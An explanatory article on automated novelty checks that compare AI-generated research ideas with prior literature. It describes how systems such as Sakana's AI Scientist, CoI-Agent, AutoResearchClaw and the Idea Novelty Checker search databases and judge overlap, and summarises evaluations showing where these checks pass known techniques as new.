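# Literature-Retrieval Novelty Checks for AI-Generated Research Ideas

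## What is a literature-based novelty check?

A literature-based novelty check is an automated step that takes a proposed research idea, searches earlier work for something close to it, and returns a verdict, a score or written feedback. Such checks are usually part of "AI scientist" systems, in which a language model proposes research ideas and, in more ambitious versions, the software also runs the experiments and writes the paper. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 17 of these systems in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* and found that those with an idea-generating stage almost always include a novelty check. The check helps decide which ideas get computing time and human attention. This matters because a model can produce thousands of proposals on a single topic, some of which restate work finished years ago.

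### From idea to verdict

In an invented example, an AI system proposes estimating how high a river has risen from ordinary traffic-camera pictures, by measuring how much of a bridge pillar still shows above the water. A novelty check would handle this idea roughly as follows, though systems differ at every step.

The check starts with a written idea, anywhere from a few sentences to a couple of pages long. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared a language model's ideas with those of human experts. The model and the experts both filled in a template with a title, problem statement, motivation, proposed method and step-by-step experiment plan. A language model turns text like this into short search queries, such as "flood level traffic camera" or "water height bridge images", and the system sends them to a scholarly database.

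Three databases come up repeatedly: Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and arXiv. Semantic Scholar is a free search engine for research papers, run by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. OpenAlex is an open catalogue of scholarly works, also run by a non-profit. Both collect records of papers from many publishers, and both let software query them directly. arXiv holds only papers that researchers post there themselves, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science, and often before any journal has reviewed them.

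The search returns a list of candidate papers, usually as titles and abstracts. The quality of that list depends heavily on how the search matches texts. Keyword search looks for shared words. BM25, a standard keyword score, gives more weight to rare shared words, so "pillar" counts for more than "image". But a relevant paper may use different words. Hydrologists call the height of a river its "stage", and engineers call a bridge pillar a "pier". A paper titled "Stage estimation from roadside video using piers" would describe the invented idea exactly but share almost no vocabulary with the queries. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier checks because they can miss an important paper that lacks the exact keyword.

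The usual remedy is to use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, built so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Software commonly measures closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. A good embedding should place the paper about stage and piers near the idea about flood levels and pillars, but it may also place a paper with a different idea nearby, such as one about measuring snow depth against fence posts.

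Next the system shortens the list, because the literature is too large for a language model to compare the idea with everything in it (*Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection*, 2025). Shahid and colleagues keep the 100 papers whose embeddings are closest to the idea's, then have a language model re-rank them and pass on the top ten.

The system then has to decide whether any of the ten candidate papers already contains the idea. It can do this with little computation by using a similarity threshold, a score above which it treats the idea as already done. More commonly, it uses a language model as a judge, showing it the idea and the candidate papers and asking whether the idea and a paper are substantially the same. Six of the seven existing checks that Liu and colleagues tested rely on a language model's judgement at some point.

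Systems also respond to the verdict in different ways, as the survey by Liu and colleagues shows. The AI Scientist, an early system from the company Sakana AI, discards an idea if its check finds it not novel. CoI-Agent (short for "chain of ideas") feeds the overlapping paper back to the model and generates again, with no limit on the number of attempts. Robin, which proposes hypotheses for laboratory biology, keeps every hypothesis and ranks them by comparing pairs, with novelty as one of five criteria. People then use the ranking to pick what to test. AutoResearchClaw only advises a person to proceed, differentiate the idea or abort.

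### New compared with what?

A novelty check needs a body of work to compare an idea against. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) starts from the principle that papers have no intrinsic novelty, and that a paper is novel "only relative to some body of prior work". In the widest sense, prior work is anything that already contains the idea, even if it is unpublished, unindexed or not in English. No check can search all of that, so a working system searches only what is in its database. In a controlled test, researchers give the system a pool, which is a fixed set of papers that it may search.

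Liu and Zhai turn the principle into requirements that any sensible novelty score should meet. Write *s*(*P*, *C*) for the score of paper *P* against pool *C*. Adding a copy of *P* to the pool must lower the score:

*s*(*P*, *C* ∪ {*P*}) < *s*(*P*, *C*)

Adding a paraphrase of *P* to the pool must lower the score too. The score should rise if the pool becomes less relevant to *P*, for example when papers from another field replace those from its own. It should fall as the pool moves later in time, because *P*'s contribution has had longer to spread into later papers. These are tendencies over many papers, and a single paper may not follow them.

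Liu and colleagues build an experiment on the same principle. They rewrite a published paper as a proposal that looks new. A check should reject the proposal when the original paper is in the pool and accept the same proposal when the original is removed.

Definitions differ on how much overlap with prior work makes an idea old. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) uses a five-point scale. A score of 1 means that every aspect of the idea already exists in prior work, 2 means that it is a minor variation, and 3 means that its parts exist but it may combine them in new ways or apply them to a new setting. A score of 4 means that the idea has aspects that existing work lacks, and 5 means that it is highly innovative and may open new directions. Many checks reduce this scale to yes or no, but they don't all use the same threshold. Shahid and colleagues count an idea as novel if it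 differs from every retrieved paper in at least one of purpose, mechanism and evaluation, if it combines these in a unique way, or if it applies them to a new domain. The literature filter of Si and colleagues rejects an idea when a single paper addresses the same problem with the same approach.

Suppose the search for the river idea finds a paper that used the same method to read flood levels off bridge pillars, but tested it in a laboratory water channel rather than on real floods, as the new idea proposes. The idea is novel under the definition of Shahid and colleagues because the evaluation differs, but the filter of Si and colleagues should reject it because the problem and approach are the same. On the five-point scale, it probably scores a 2. All three answers are defensible, so a check's result is hard to interpret without knowing which definition of "novel" it uses.

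### Why a match settles more than an empty search

A literature-based novelty check can show that an idea is old by finding one earlier paper that contains the whole idea, but it can't show that an idea is new, however many irrelevant results it returns. When a search finds no match, the idea may still be in the database under different wording, in a database the system didn't query, in a Portuguese thesis, or in the files of a laboratory that tried it and didn't write it up.

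This asymmetry has long shaped when patent examiners may stop searching. Under the World Intellectual Property Organization's *PCT International Search and Preliminary Examination Guidelines*, which cover searches on international patent applications, an examiner may stop on finding a document that clearly shows that nothing claimed is novel. A document that anticipates only some versions of the invention isn't enough, and neither is a web page whose date is in doubt. If no document meets this standard, the examiner stops when the chance of finding more becomes very low for the effort needed. Stopping at that point doesn't prove that the invention is new. WIPO concedes that a search may be incomplete because text search has limits and classification systems have flaws. The European Patent Office also concedes in *Scope of the search* that a search cannot always be complete, because every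 retrieval system is imperfect.

Automated checks have the same limitation, although a one-word verdict of "novel" hides it. According to Liu and colleagues, CoI-Agent even passes an idea when its search finds nothing.

A match can also be wrong, since the judge can mistake a merely related paper for the same idea. Recall is the share of the relevant papers that a search finds. When only one paper contains the idea, recall is the chance of finding that paper. The catch rate is the share of already-done ideas that the whole check rejects, and it depends on both the search and the judge. Suppose the search finds the crucial paper 70% of the time, and the judge recognises it in 90% of those cases. If the judge rejects an old idea only when it recognises that paper, the catch rate is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Out of 100 old ideas, the check rejects 63 and accepts 37 as new. Those 37 are false passes,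 and 30 of them would remain even with a perfect judge, because the search didn't return the crucial paper.

The opposite error is a false rejection, which happens when the check rejects a new idea as already done. If the same check rejects 10 out of 100 new ideas, its false-rejection rate is 0.10. Informedness, or *J*, is the catch rate minus the false-rejection rate, which here is 0.63 − 0.10 = 0.53. A perfect check has a *J* of 1. A check that rejects everything has a catch rate of 1 and a false-rejection rate of 1, so its *J* is 0, the same as for a check that accepts everything. A high catch rate is therefore almost meaningless without the false-rejection rate.

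### Duplicate removal and plagiarism detection

Two other procedures resemble a novelty check but do different jobs. The first is removing duplicates within a batch. Si and colleagues had a language model write 4,000 short ideas on each topic, computed the cosine similarity of every pair, and dropped ideas that scored above 0.8 against another, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. The model repeated itself so much that only about 5% survived, or some 200 ideas per topic. All 200 could still have been published already, so the system also had a separate literature filter. The second is asking a model to judge novelty without searching the literature, which some pipelines do instead of running such a filter. In AI-Researcher, as described in the survey by Liu and colleagues, a model picks the most novel of five ideas with its search tools switched off.

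The other is plagiarism detection, which usually looks for text that matches an earlier source. A novelty check has to find matching substance, even where no sentence is the same. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), experts found AI-generated research documents that borrowed their methods from existing papers without acknowledgement, and plagiarism detectors missed them. Plagiarism detection may be becoming more like novelty checking. Entries listed in the *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, a report on a recurring research competition, combine keyword and embedding search to trace the sources of machine-generated plagiarism, which is close to the first half of a novelty check.

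### Before language models

The oldest related practice is the patent search, which looks for "prior art". WIPO includes in this everything made available to the public anywhere in the world, in any language and of any age. Text-retrieval researchers later took up a much narrower problem. From 2002 to 2004 the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a US government programme for testing search systems, ran a task in which software read a series of news articles and marked the sentences that were relevant and new. *Novelty Detection* (Soboroff and Harman, 2005) explains that "new" meant only that the information had not appeared earlier in that set. *The Nature of Novelty Detection* (Zhao, Zhang and Ma, 2018) describes a common method, which compares each sentence with every earlier one and calls it redundant if the highest similarity score exceeds a threshold. Many systems marked far too many sentences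 as new. In 2004 they marked 41% of all sentences as new on average, compared with 8.4% for the human assessor.

A separate tradition measures novelty from a paper's citations instead of its text. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) examined the pairs of journals cited together in 17.9 million papers. They counted a pair as novel if it occurred less often than in randomly rewired citation networks. This measures how unusual a paper's mix of cited journals is, and Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2020), in *New and Atypical Combinations*, found on some 230,000 physics articles that it overlaps with interdisciplinarity. It can't show whether somebody has had the idea before, since a paper can repeat old work while citing an unusual mix of journals. It also requires a reference list, which a newly generated idea often doesn't have.

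## How does the AI Scientist check whether an idea is new?

The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI, discards ideas that its novelty check finds are not new. Its developers published both the prompts and the code, so readers can examine the check in detail. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version, which does machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. A user supplies a code template, which is a small working experiment such as training a language model on the works of Shakespeare. The system proposes changes to that code, checks the proposals against the literature, runs the experiments and writes them up for about $10 to $15 a paper. An old idea that gets past the check therefore costs money and computing time, and may end up as a paper.

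### The 2024 check, step by step

The check works on a short record that a language model writes for each idea. The record has six fields: a name, a title, an outline of the experiment, and ratings from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. The outline is mostly a list of code changes. For example, one record proposes modifying a component called "MLPDenoiser" to have two parallel branches. The record has no field for the research problem or the motivation, the parts of an idea that look most like a paper's abstract.

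The same model then judges the idea. Lu and colleagues instruct it to check whether the idea overlaps significantly with existing literature or is "already well explored", and to "be a harsh critic for novelty". They also ask it to make sure the idea contributes enough for a new conference or workshop paper. This mixes two questions, since an idea can be new but too slight to publish.

The search then runs as a loop:

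1. The model reads the idea, the template code and a description of the research task. It has no search results yet.
2. It writes some brief reasoning, and then either gives a verdict or writes one search query.
3. The software sends the query to Semantic Scholar and shows the model the top ten results.
4. The model reads the results, and again either gives a verdict or writes another query.
5. The loop stops when the model writes "Decision made: novel" or "Decision made: not novel", or after ten rounds.

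*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) reports that the model receives the title, authors, venue, year, citation count and abstract of each result. It doesn't receive the full text, so it can miss a method that a paper describes only in its later pages. With ten rounds and ten results per query, at most 90 results can affect the verdict, because the model has no results in the first round and never receives the results of a query it writes in the last. Some of those 90 will usually be repeats.

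The model should answer "novel" if it has searched sufficiently without finding a paper that "significantly overlaps" with the idea. Lu and colleagues don't define how much searching is sufficient or how much overlap is significant. The model may stop at any round, and the prompt doesn't rule out a verdict in the first round, before any search.

The prompt also includes a tip that a query works best if the model can recall the paper's exact name or its authors. This tip is sensible for finding a famous paper, but a novelty check also has to find papers the model doesn't know. In the invented river example, a model that had never seen "Stage estimation from roadside video using piers" couldn't search for it by name.

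An idea fails the check if ten rounds pass without a verdict, because the released code treats every idea as not novel unless the model writes "Decision made: novel". This cautious default is the opposite of CoI-Agent's rule, which passes an idea when the search finds nothing. But it only matters when the model gives no verdict. If the model searches badly, finds nothing relevant and declares the idea novel, an old idea will still pass.

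### The verdict and the novelty rating

The 1–10 novelty rating in the record is separate from the verdict. The model gives the rating when it writes the idea, before the check has searched for anything. After the search, the software stores the verdict as true or false in an extra field called "novel". This field affects what happens next, but Beel and colleagues found that the three ratings played no part in later processing. Shahid and colleagues accordingly class the AI Scientist with the checks that give a yes-or-no answer.

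The rating and the verdict can disagree. Lu and colleagues print the ideas from one run in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 proposed experiments on "grokking", which is when a neural network suddenly starts to generalize long after memorizing its training data. The seed idea, which people had supplied, was about changing the batch size during training, and it passed the check with a novelty rating of only 4. A later idea, which linked grokking to another known phenomenon, double descent, had a rating of 9 but failed.

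The ratings also barely distinguish one idea from another. Of the first 45 ideas the model generated in this run, 44 had a novelty rating of 8 or 9, and one had a 7. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to overestimate how novel, interesting and feasible an idea is.

The check gave opposite verdicts on two similar ideas in the same run. The sixteenth idea, which passed, was to prune a network (remove its smallest weights) at several points in training and then train what was left from its original starting values. The twentieth, which failed, was to prune a network over several rounds, resetting the remaining weights to their original values each time. The two experiments differ in some details, but the most obvious difference is that the twentieth idea has "lottery tickets" in its title. This is the established name for small subnetworks that train well on their own, and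 it may have led the search to earlier papers. One pair isn't enough to confirm this, since a language model may also give different verdicts on the same idea from one attempt to the next.

### How many ideas passed

Lu and colleagues ran the system with four language models on three templates. The table shows how many ideas passed the check.

| Model | Diffusion models | Language models | Grokking | Total |
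|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 49 of 51 | 50 of 52 | 47 of 51 | 146 of 154 (95%) |
| GPT-4o | 41 of 51 | 44 of 52 | 51 of 51 | 136 of 154 (88%) |
| DeepSeek Coder | 42 of 51 | 37 of 52 | 46 of 51 | 125 of 154 (81%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31 of 51 | 41 of 52 | 36 of 51 | 108 of 154 (70%) |

Altogether, 515 of 616 ideas (84%) passed. This high pass rate is hard to interpret because a good check would produce it if most of the ideas were new, but a lenient check would produce it even if most were old. Lu and colleagues didn't have experts establish which ideas were new, so the table doesn't show what share of old ideas the check caught or what share of new ones it wrongly rejected.

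As Lu and colleagues point out, the differences between models are also hard to interpret because each model judged only its own ideas. Llama's low pass rate could mean that its ideas were less original or that it judged more strictly. Having every model judge the same set of ideas could separate these two explanations.

There is some reason to doubt that 84% of the ideas were new. Lu and colleagues report that the system often came up with very similar ideas in different runs, and even with different models. An idea that several models produce independently may well have occurred to a human researcher too.

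### Version 2: search as advice

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2025) removed the code template and moved the literature search into idea generation, so the model can query Semantic Scholar while it is still developing a proposal. This change was meant to avoid relying solely on "post-hoc checks".

The code that the blogger codepointer quotes in *Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature* gives the model only two actions while it writes an idea: searching Semantic Scholar or finalizing the idea. The model's instructions end with a note that it "should perform at least one literature search before finalizing". Nothing in the quoted code stops the model from finalizing an idea without searching, though the blogger describes the search as forced.

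Version 2 has no separate verdict on whether an idea is new. If the model finds a paper that matches its idea, it can change the idea, drop it or continue anyway. An early search could well produce better ideas than a filter at the end, because the model can avoid existing work before it settles on a plan. But the system no longer records which ideas it considered old, so nobody can calculate a pass rate like the one for the 2024 version.

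A person chooses which idea to run by giving the launch program its number on the list. Yamada and colleagues describe choosing ideas for three AI-written papers that they submitted to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The system first generated about twenty ideas, then about twenty more after the researchers changed the prompt to encourage practical applications. The researchers picked three of these forty or so ideas that suited the workshop's theme and seemed interesting. They ran each idea several times and chose the best manuscript for each. One of the three papers received reviewer scores high enough for acceptance.

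Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) gives a shorter account, in which people "merely" provided the broad topic and picked three papers to submit. It omits the choice among forty ideas, which came at the point where the 2024 version checked for novelty. The company's researchers read the three papers and considered their ideas original, though preliminary, but this was their own opinion rather than the result of an automated check. Yamada and colleagues also concede that generating "genuinely novel, high-impact hypotheses" remains difficult for automated systems.

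### The description in *Nature*

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in March 2026, is the developers' account of both versions. It reports that the template-based version runs up to ten rounds of searches and discards ideas with "high semantic similarity to existing works".

The AI Scientist's language model reads abstracts and gives its verdict in words. The prompts published in 2024 contain no similarity score, such as the cosine similarity of two embeddings, to compare with a threshold. The strictness of the check therefore depends on what the model counts as a significant overlap, and switching to another model can change the standard even if the prompt stays the same.

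The *Nature* paper and Yamada and colleagues both describe literature search as part of idea writing in the version without a template. The *Nature* paper adds that people filtered the outputs at each stage of the workshop experiment. They used three criteria for the final selection, none of which was novelty: the idea had to fit the workshop's topic, the code had to implement it correctly and run without errors, and the manuscript had to have the right format.

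### An independent test on recommender systems

Beel and colleagues installed and ran the 2024 version themselves. They chose a subject they knew well, "green" recommender systems, which aim to recommend films or products while using less energy. Their template trained FunkSVD, a simple algorithm that gives each user and each film a short list of numbers and combines the two lists to predict a rating. The data came from MovieLens-100k, a standard collection of 100,000 film ratings, and the language model was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

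The system needs seed ideas to start from, and the researchers supplied two that they knew were not new. One was to adapt the learning rate, which is the size of the steps a model takes during training. The other was e-fold cross-validation, a recently proposed way to save energy when testing a model by choosing the number of test rounds as it goes along. The system then generated ten ideas of its own:

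- factor pruning
- dynamic factor adjustment
- green metrics for recommender systems
- quantization, which stores numbers less precisely to save energy
- time-aware early stopping
- interaction-priority training
- micro-batching
- sparse-aware training
- cluster-aware training
- hybrid matrix factorization

The check labelled all ten ideas and both seed ideas as novel. Beel and colleagues identify at least four of these twelve as known techniques: micro-batching, hybrid matrix factorization and the two seeds. They also consider many of the others to be existing techniques applied to a particular algorithm. The check had rejected some ideas in their earlier trials, though.

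Micro-batching is the clearest error. The idea was to use it in stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks and many other models. This method adjusts a model's parameters *θ* in small steps, each calculated from a batch *B* of training examples:

*θ* ← *θ* − *η* · (1/|*B*|) · Σ<sub>*i*∈*B*</sub> ∇*ℓ*<sub>*i*</sub>(*θ*)

Here *ℓ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the model's error on example *i*, ∇*ℓ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and *η* is the learning rate. The batch can contain any number of examples, from one to all of them. Using small batches is standard practice, and introductory courses teach it. "Micro-batching" can also mean splitting a batch into pieces that fit in memory and adding up the results, which is also routine.

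The verdict doesn't meet the standard in the AI Scientist's own prompt, under which the model must act as a harsh critic and reject anything "already well explored", as micro-batching clearly is. The verdict is easier to defend under the looser definition of Shahid and colleagues, in which a new domain is enough to make an idea novel, because the idea applies micro-batching to the energy use of recommender systems. Beel and colleagues accept that some of the ideas may be new within recommender systems.

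Beel and colleagues blame the errors on keyword matching, which is plausible for some of the ideas but doesn't fit e-fold cross-validation very well. Semantic Scholar already had papers under that name, so a keyword search should have found them. Either the model didn't search for the name, the papers weren't among the top ten results, or the search returned them and the model passed the idea anyway. The explanation also fits micro-batching poorly, because GPT-4o's training data almost certainly included the technique and the model could have rejected the idea without searching. The model's judgement may therefore be at least part of the problem.

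The later stages didn't correct these errors. The system runs a separate literature search when it writes a paper, but its paper on e-fold cross-validation still didn't cite the existing work. The system's automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven completed papers, but for reasons such as the use of a single small dataset. It missed the most serious flaws that Beel and colleagues found.

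### The 2025 replication

In July 2025 Papoyan, a student at the University of Siegen, where Beel works, repeated the test as coursework in *AI Scientist in Practice*. Papoyan used the same language model and dataset and ran eight pipelines, each meant to go from an idea to a paper. Three failed because of programming or execution errors. Papoyan judged all five ideas in the experiments to be already known, but the check labelled four of them novel, again including micro-batching.

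This replication is weaker evidence than the original test because Papoyan judged novelty from general knowledge of machine learning, without systematically comparing the ideas with the literature. It also isn't fully independent, since Beel co-taught the course. Still, it shows that the micro-batching error wasn't an isolated case.

The two tests show that the 2024 check, run with GPT-4o, can pass textbook techniques as new, but not how often it does so. Across the four known ideas that Beel and colleagues name and Papoyan's five, the check caught one of nine, a catch rate of 11%. If these were nine independent trials, the 95% confidence interval would run from under 1% to 48%. The true uncertainty is larger because both tests used the same model, dataset and subject, and both included micro-batching. Neither test included ideas that experts had confirmed as new, so the results can't be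 used to calculate a false-rejection rate or informedness.

Recommender systems may also be an unusually hard case for the AI Scientist. A template built around one simple algorithm leaves little room for original proposals, so a larger share of the ideas may be old than in other fields. The problem occurs in other subjects too, since experts in Gupta and Pruthi's study judged some of the AI Scientist's papers to be copied from earlier work.

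The results are weaker evidence about checks that use newer models. Much stronger models have appeared since GPT-4o's release in May 2024, and one of them would probably recognise micro-batching immediately. It would still depend on Semantic Scholar for papers it hadn't learned about in training, and would still get only ten abstracts per query. Measuring how much a better model helps requires testing the check on many more ideas whose novelty is known in advance, as Liu and colleagues did with the AI Scientist's check in 2026.

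## How do other systems search the literature and decide?

In most novelty checks, as in the AI Scientist's, a model writes queries, a database returns papers, and a model compares them with the idea. The checks differ in how much of the idea they cover, how many papers they compare it with, and what happens after a bad result. Liu and colleagues record these details in their survey, which counts 17 systems in its text but lists 16 in its main table. Some of the systems never compare an idea with newly retrieved papers. ResearchAgent, for example, has a model rate an idea's originality from 1 to 5 without a new search, and uses the rating only to improve the idea. Agent Laboratory has no novelty check before its experiments.

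The table compares seven designs. It follows the survey, with details from the systems' own papers where they add to it.

| System | Text checked | Source searched | Papers compared | Decision rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | Short record of the idea | Semantic Scholar | Ten per query, at most 90 | Model declares the idea novel or not; no verdict means not novel | Discards the idea |
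| Filter of Si and colleagues | Full proposal, one or two pages | Semantic Scholar | Ten, one at a time | One matching paper is enough to reject | Removes the proposal |
| CoI-Agent | Motivation, novelty and method as one text | Semantic Scholar | Up to 15, all together | Rejects if the idea and a paper are practically identical; an empty search means novel | Generates the idea again |
| AutoResearchClaw | Topic and up to four hypotheses | OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, arXiv | Up to 15 for each of five queries, plus papers found earlier | Share of keywords in common | Advises a person |
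| Idea Novelty Checker | The idea and its facets, such as purpose and mechanism | Semantic Scholar | 100, narrowed to ten | Model applies a written definition and labelled examples | Gives a label and reasons; a person may override it |
| Co-Scientist | Hypothesis and research goal | Nothing at first, then the web or the user's own documents | Varies | Model's judgement | Drops old ideas at the first review |
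| Robin | Hypothesis and a literature report | Literature already in the report | None directly | Better of two candidates on five criteria | Ranks candidates for people |

### Asking about each paper, or about all of them together

Si and colleagues' filter runs late in their system, after the system has removed near-duplicate ideas and expanded each remaining one into a full proposal. The filter therefore receives much more text than the AI Scientist's check. A language model writes keyword queries for Semantic Scholar and scores the returned papers for relevance. A model then compares the proposal with each of the ten highest-scoring papers by answering a yes-or-no question, which Liu and colleagues give as "same problem and same approach?". A single yes removes the proposal. Si and colleagues themselves describe the standard as whether the paper and the idea are "equivalent", which allows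 less difference in detail.

When Si and colleagues use the same search module to gather papers that inspire new ideas, they favour empirical papers with computational experiments and leave out surveys, position papers and analyses. If the novelty filter kept this preference, it would probably miss an idea that had appeared only in a position paper.

Shahid and colleagues print the output of one of these comparisons. The idea was to describe the creators of online teaching materials by what they had made and by an inferred "teaching persona", so that learners could discover new educators. The closest paper described scientists by their publications and inferred personas, so that researchers could discover new colleagues. The model summarized the problem and approach of each, listed the differences and judged the idea novel because one concerned education and the other research. Human experts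 also labelled it novel. But the technique is nearly the same in both, so a change of setting can be enough for an idea to pass the check.

The filter rarely rejected anything. Together with a separate feasibility check, it removed about 1% of the proposals, which is roughly two of the 200 or so on each topic. If each of the ten comparisons had the same independent probability *q* of a yes, the share of proposals removed would be

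1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>10</sup>

For this to equal 1%, *q* must be about 0.001, or one yes in a thousand comparisons. Either almost all the proposals were new, or the model rarely answered yes even when it should have, and we can't tell which from the removal rate alone.

CoI-Agent checks an idea against all the retrieved papers at once. *Chain of Ideas* (Li, Xu et al., 2024) describes how the system generates ideas. It first arranges papers in chains of up to five, each building on the one before. To extend a chain forward, it picks the closest paper by embedding similarity from those that cite the latest one. To extend it backward, a model reads the earliest paper and picks its most relevant reference. A model then predicts where the chain is heading and turns the prediction into an idea. This makes a novelty check especially important, since other researchers may already have taken the obvious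 next step.

According to the survey, a model writes up to three queries and the search returns up to five papers for each, so the check compares an idea with at most 15 papers. The check also has a date cutoff and a list of papers to ignore. A model reads the idea alongside the retrieved papers and returns its reasoning, a similarity score of 0 or 1, a summary of the idea and the most similar paper's number. If the score is 1, the system writes a new idea, with the rejected one in the prompt as an example to avoid.

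Under the prompt, the model should report plagiarism only if the idea and a paper "can be considered identical". Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues describe a lower standard, under which the system refines an idea that has "substantial similarity" to existing work. For example, the river idea from the first section is substantially similar to an earlier paper that tested the same method in a laboratory channel, but a model could reasonably classify the two as not identical.

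A model that compares the idea with one paper at a time is less likely to skip a detail, but any of the ten comparisons can produce a false match. A model that reads all the papers at once gives a single verdict, but Shahid and colleagues warn that models often overlook instructions when a prompt contains very many papers. Fifteen abstracts are probably too few for this to be a serious problem.

### Counting shared keywords

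AutoResearchClaw (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper, and its novelty check doesn't use a language model. The first stage, before any search, prompts a model to consider whether a reviewer would call the topic already well known. The fourth stage collects papers. In the eighth, three copies of a model generate arguments about possible hypotheses in the roles of innovator, pragmatist and contrarian. Another step then merges these arguments into two to four testable hypotheses, each of which must include an argument for why it is new.

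The survey places the novelty check at this eighth stage. It sends up to five queries to OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and arXiv and adds the papers from the fourth stage. It then measures how many keywords the hypotheses share with each paper's title and abstract, using the Jaccard similarity. For two sets of keywords *A* and *B*, this is the number of keywords in both sets divided by the number in either:

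|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Suppose the keywords of the river idea are "flood", "level", "traffic", "camera", "bridge" and "pillar". A paper about counting cars on flooded bridges might have "flood", "traffic", "camera", "bridge", "car" and "counting". The two sets share four of their eight distinct keywords, so the score is 0.5. "Stage estimation from roadside video using piers", the paper that contains the idea, has none of the idea's keywords in its title, so it scores 0 unless its abstract uses some of them.

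The check does have some advantages. It searches more databases than the other checks in the table, needs no model calls for the comparison, and always gives the same score for the same papers. A person can see exactly which words produced the score. Even if the score leads to advice to abort, nothing happens automatically.

### Searching widely and narrowing by facet

The Idea Novelty Checker of Shahid and colleagues uses a much more elaborate process to choose papers. It searches Semantic Scholar in two ways. First, GPT-4o suggests keywords and possible paper titles, which the system uses as ordinary queries. Second, the system submits the whole idea to a snippet search, which looks for similar passages of about 500 words inside papers. The snippet search can find a method that a paper describes only in its body. If the idea grew out of particular papers, the system can also add papers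 related to them.

After the embedding step cuts the list to 100 papers, GPT-4o reorders them by facet, comparing the idea's application domain, purpose, mechanism and evaluation with those of each paper. Papers that match on every facet come first, then those that match on domain and purpose, then those that share a purpose, mechanism or evaluation, and finally weaker partial matches. For the river idea, the paper about stage and piers should rank first. A paper about forecasting floods from rainfall would probably rank above the one that measures snow depth against fence posts, although the snow paper's method is closer to the idea's.

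The judge, also GPT-4o, receives the titles and abstracts of the top ten papers. This partly wastes the snippet search, because the system may find the right paper but the judge may not recognise it if the crucial passage is deep in the text and the abstract doesn't mention it.

The judge also receives the definition of novelty from the first section, under which an idea is new if it differs from every retrieved paper in at least one facet. It is given fifteen expert-labelled ideas as examples of how to apply this definition. The distinctions can be fine, as two of the printed ideas show. Both proposed a framework for aligning language models' evaluations with human preferences and planned a qualitative study, and their lists of closest papers largely overlapped. The experts called one old because existing tools already used people's feedback to refine evaluation criteria. They called the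 other new, and the checker agreed because the idea set out how people and models would take turns and communicate, which the retrieved papers didn't.

### Agreement with human labels

Shahid and colleagues needed human labels to test the checker, and two of them labelled 51 ideas as novel, moderately novel or not novel. Most of the ideas came from Scideator, an idea-generation tool. To measure agreement they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

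*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of ideas on which two labellers agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two experts reached 0.64. They sometimes relied on their wider knowledge of the field because the retrieved papers often weren't enough to settle the question.

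In a second round, again with 51 ideas, the experts used only two labels and judged only from the papers they were given. Kappa rose slightly to 0.68. They still disagreed about eight ideas, in four cases because one expert had overlooked a detail in a paper. The resulting labels are more consistent, but they only indicate whether an idea is new compared with ten particular papers, so an idea labeled "novel" could still be well known.

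The two rounds produced 67 ideas with agreed labels. Shahid and colleagues kept 32 of these for testing, including 13 labeled not novel, and used the rest as examples or for tuning. They gave every check the same ten papers for each idea, so the test compared how the checks judged novelty but not how they searched.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the Idea Novelty Checker agreed with the experts on 81% of the 32 test ideas, with a kappa of 0.59. The prompt from Si and colleagues' filter agreed on 78%, with a kappa of 0.52. Shahid and colleagues report this as about 13% higher agreement, which is the relative difference between the two kappas. But the Idea Novelty Checker agreed with the experts on only one more idea, 26 compared with 25.

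The AI Scientist's prompt did much worse, with 47% agreement and a kappa of 0.05. Always answering "novel" would have given 59% agreement. In 18 of the 32 cases the prompt produced no verdict, which counted as "not novel". Only 13 ideas had that label, so at least five of the 18 defaults were wrong. The test may also have suited this prompt badly, because the prompt was written for a model that runs its own searches and works with a code template. In one printed example, the idea was about finding educators, but the model discussed a language model that predicts text one character at a time, apparently the subject of the code.

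Changing the model made a bigger difference than replacing Si and colleagues' prompt with the new one. Their prompt agreed with the experts on 56% of ideas with Claude Sonnet 3.5, the model they had used in their own system, and on 78% with GPT-4o. The labelled examples also helped. A plain prompt without them scored 68%, about four ideas fewer than the full version. Part of this gain may come from matching the habits of the two experts, since they labelled both the examples and the test ideas. Most of the ideas also came from the same tool. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

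In a further experiment, Shahid and colleagues tested the search on 58 old ideas, the 13 from the test set and 45 from published papers on language processing. The complete system, now with o3-mini as the judge, rejected 52 of them (90%). It rejected only eight when they replaced the facet-based ranking with a ranking by general relevance, six with embeddings alone, and three with keyword search alone.

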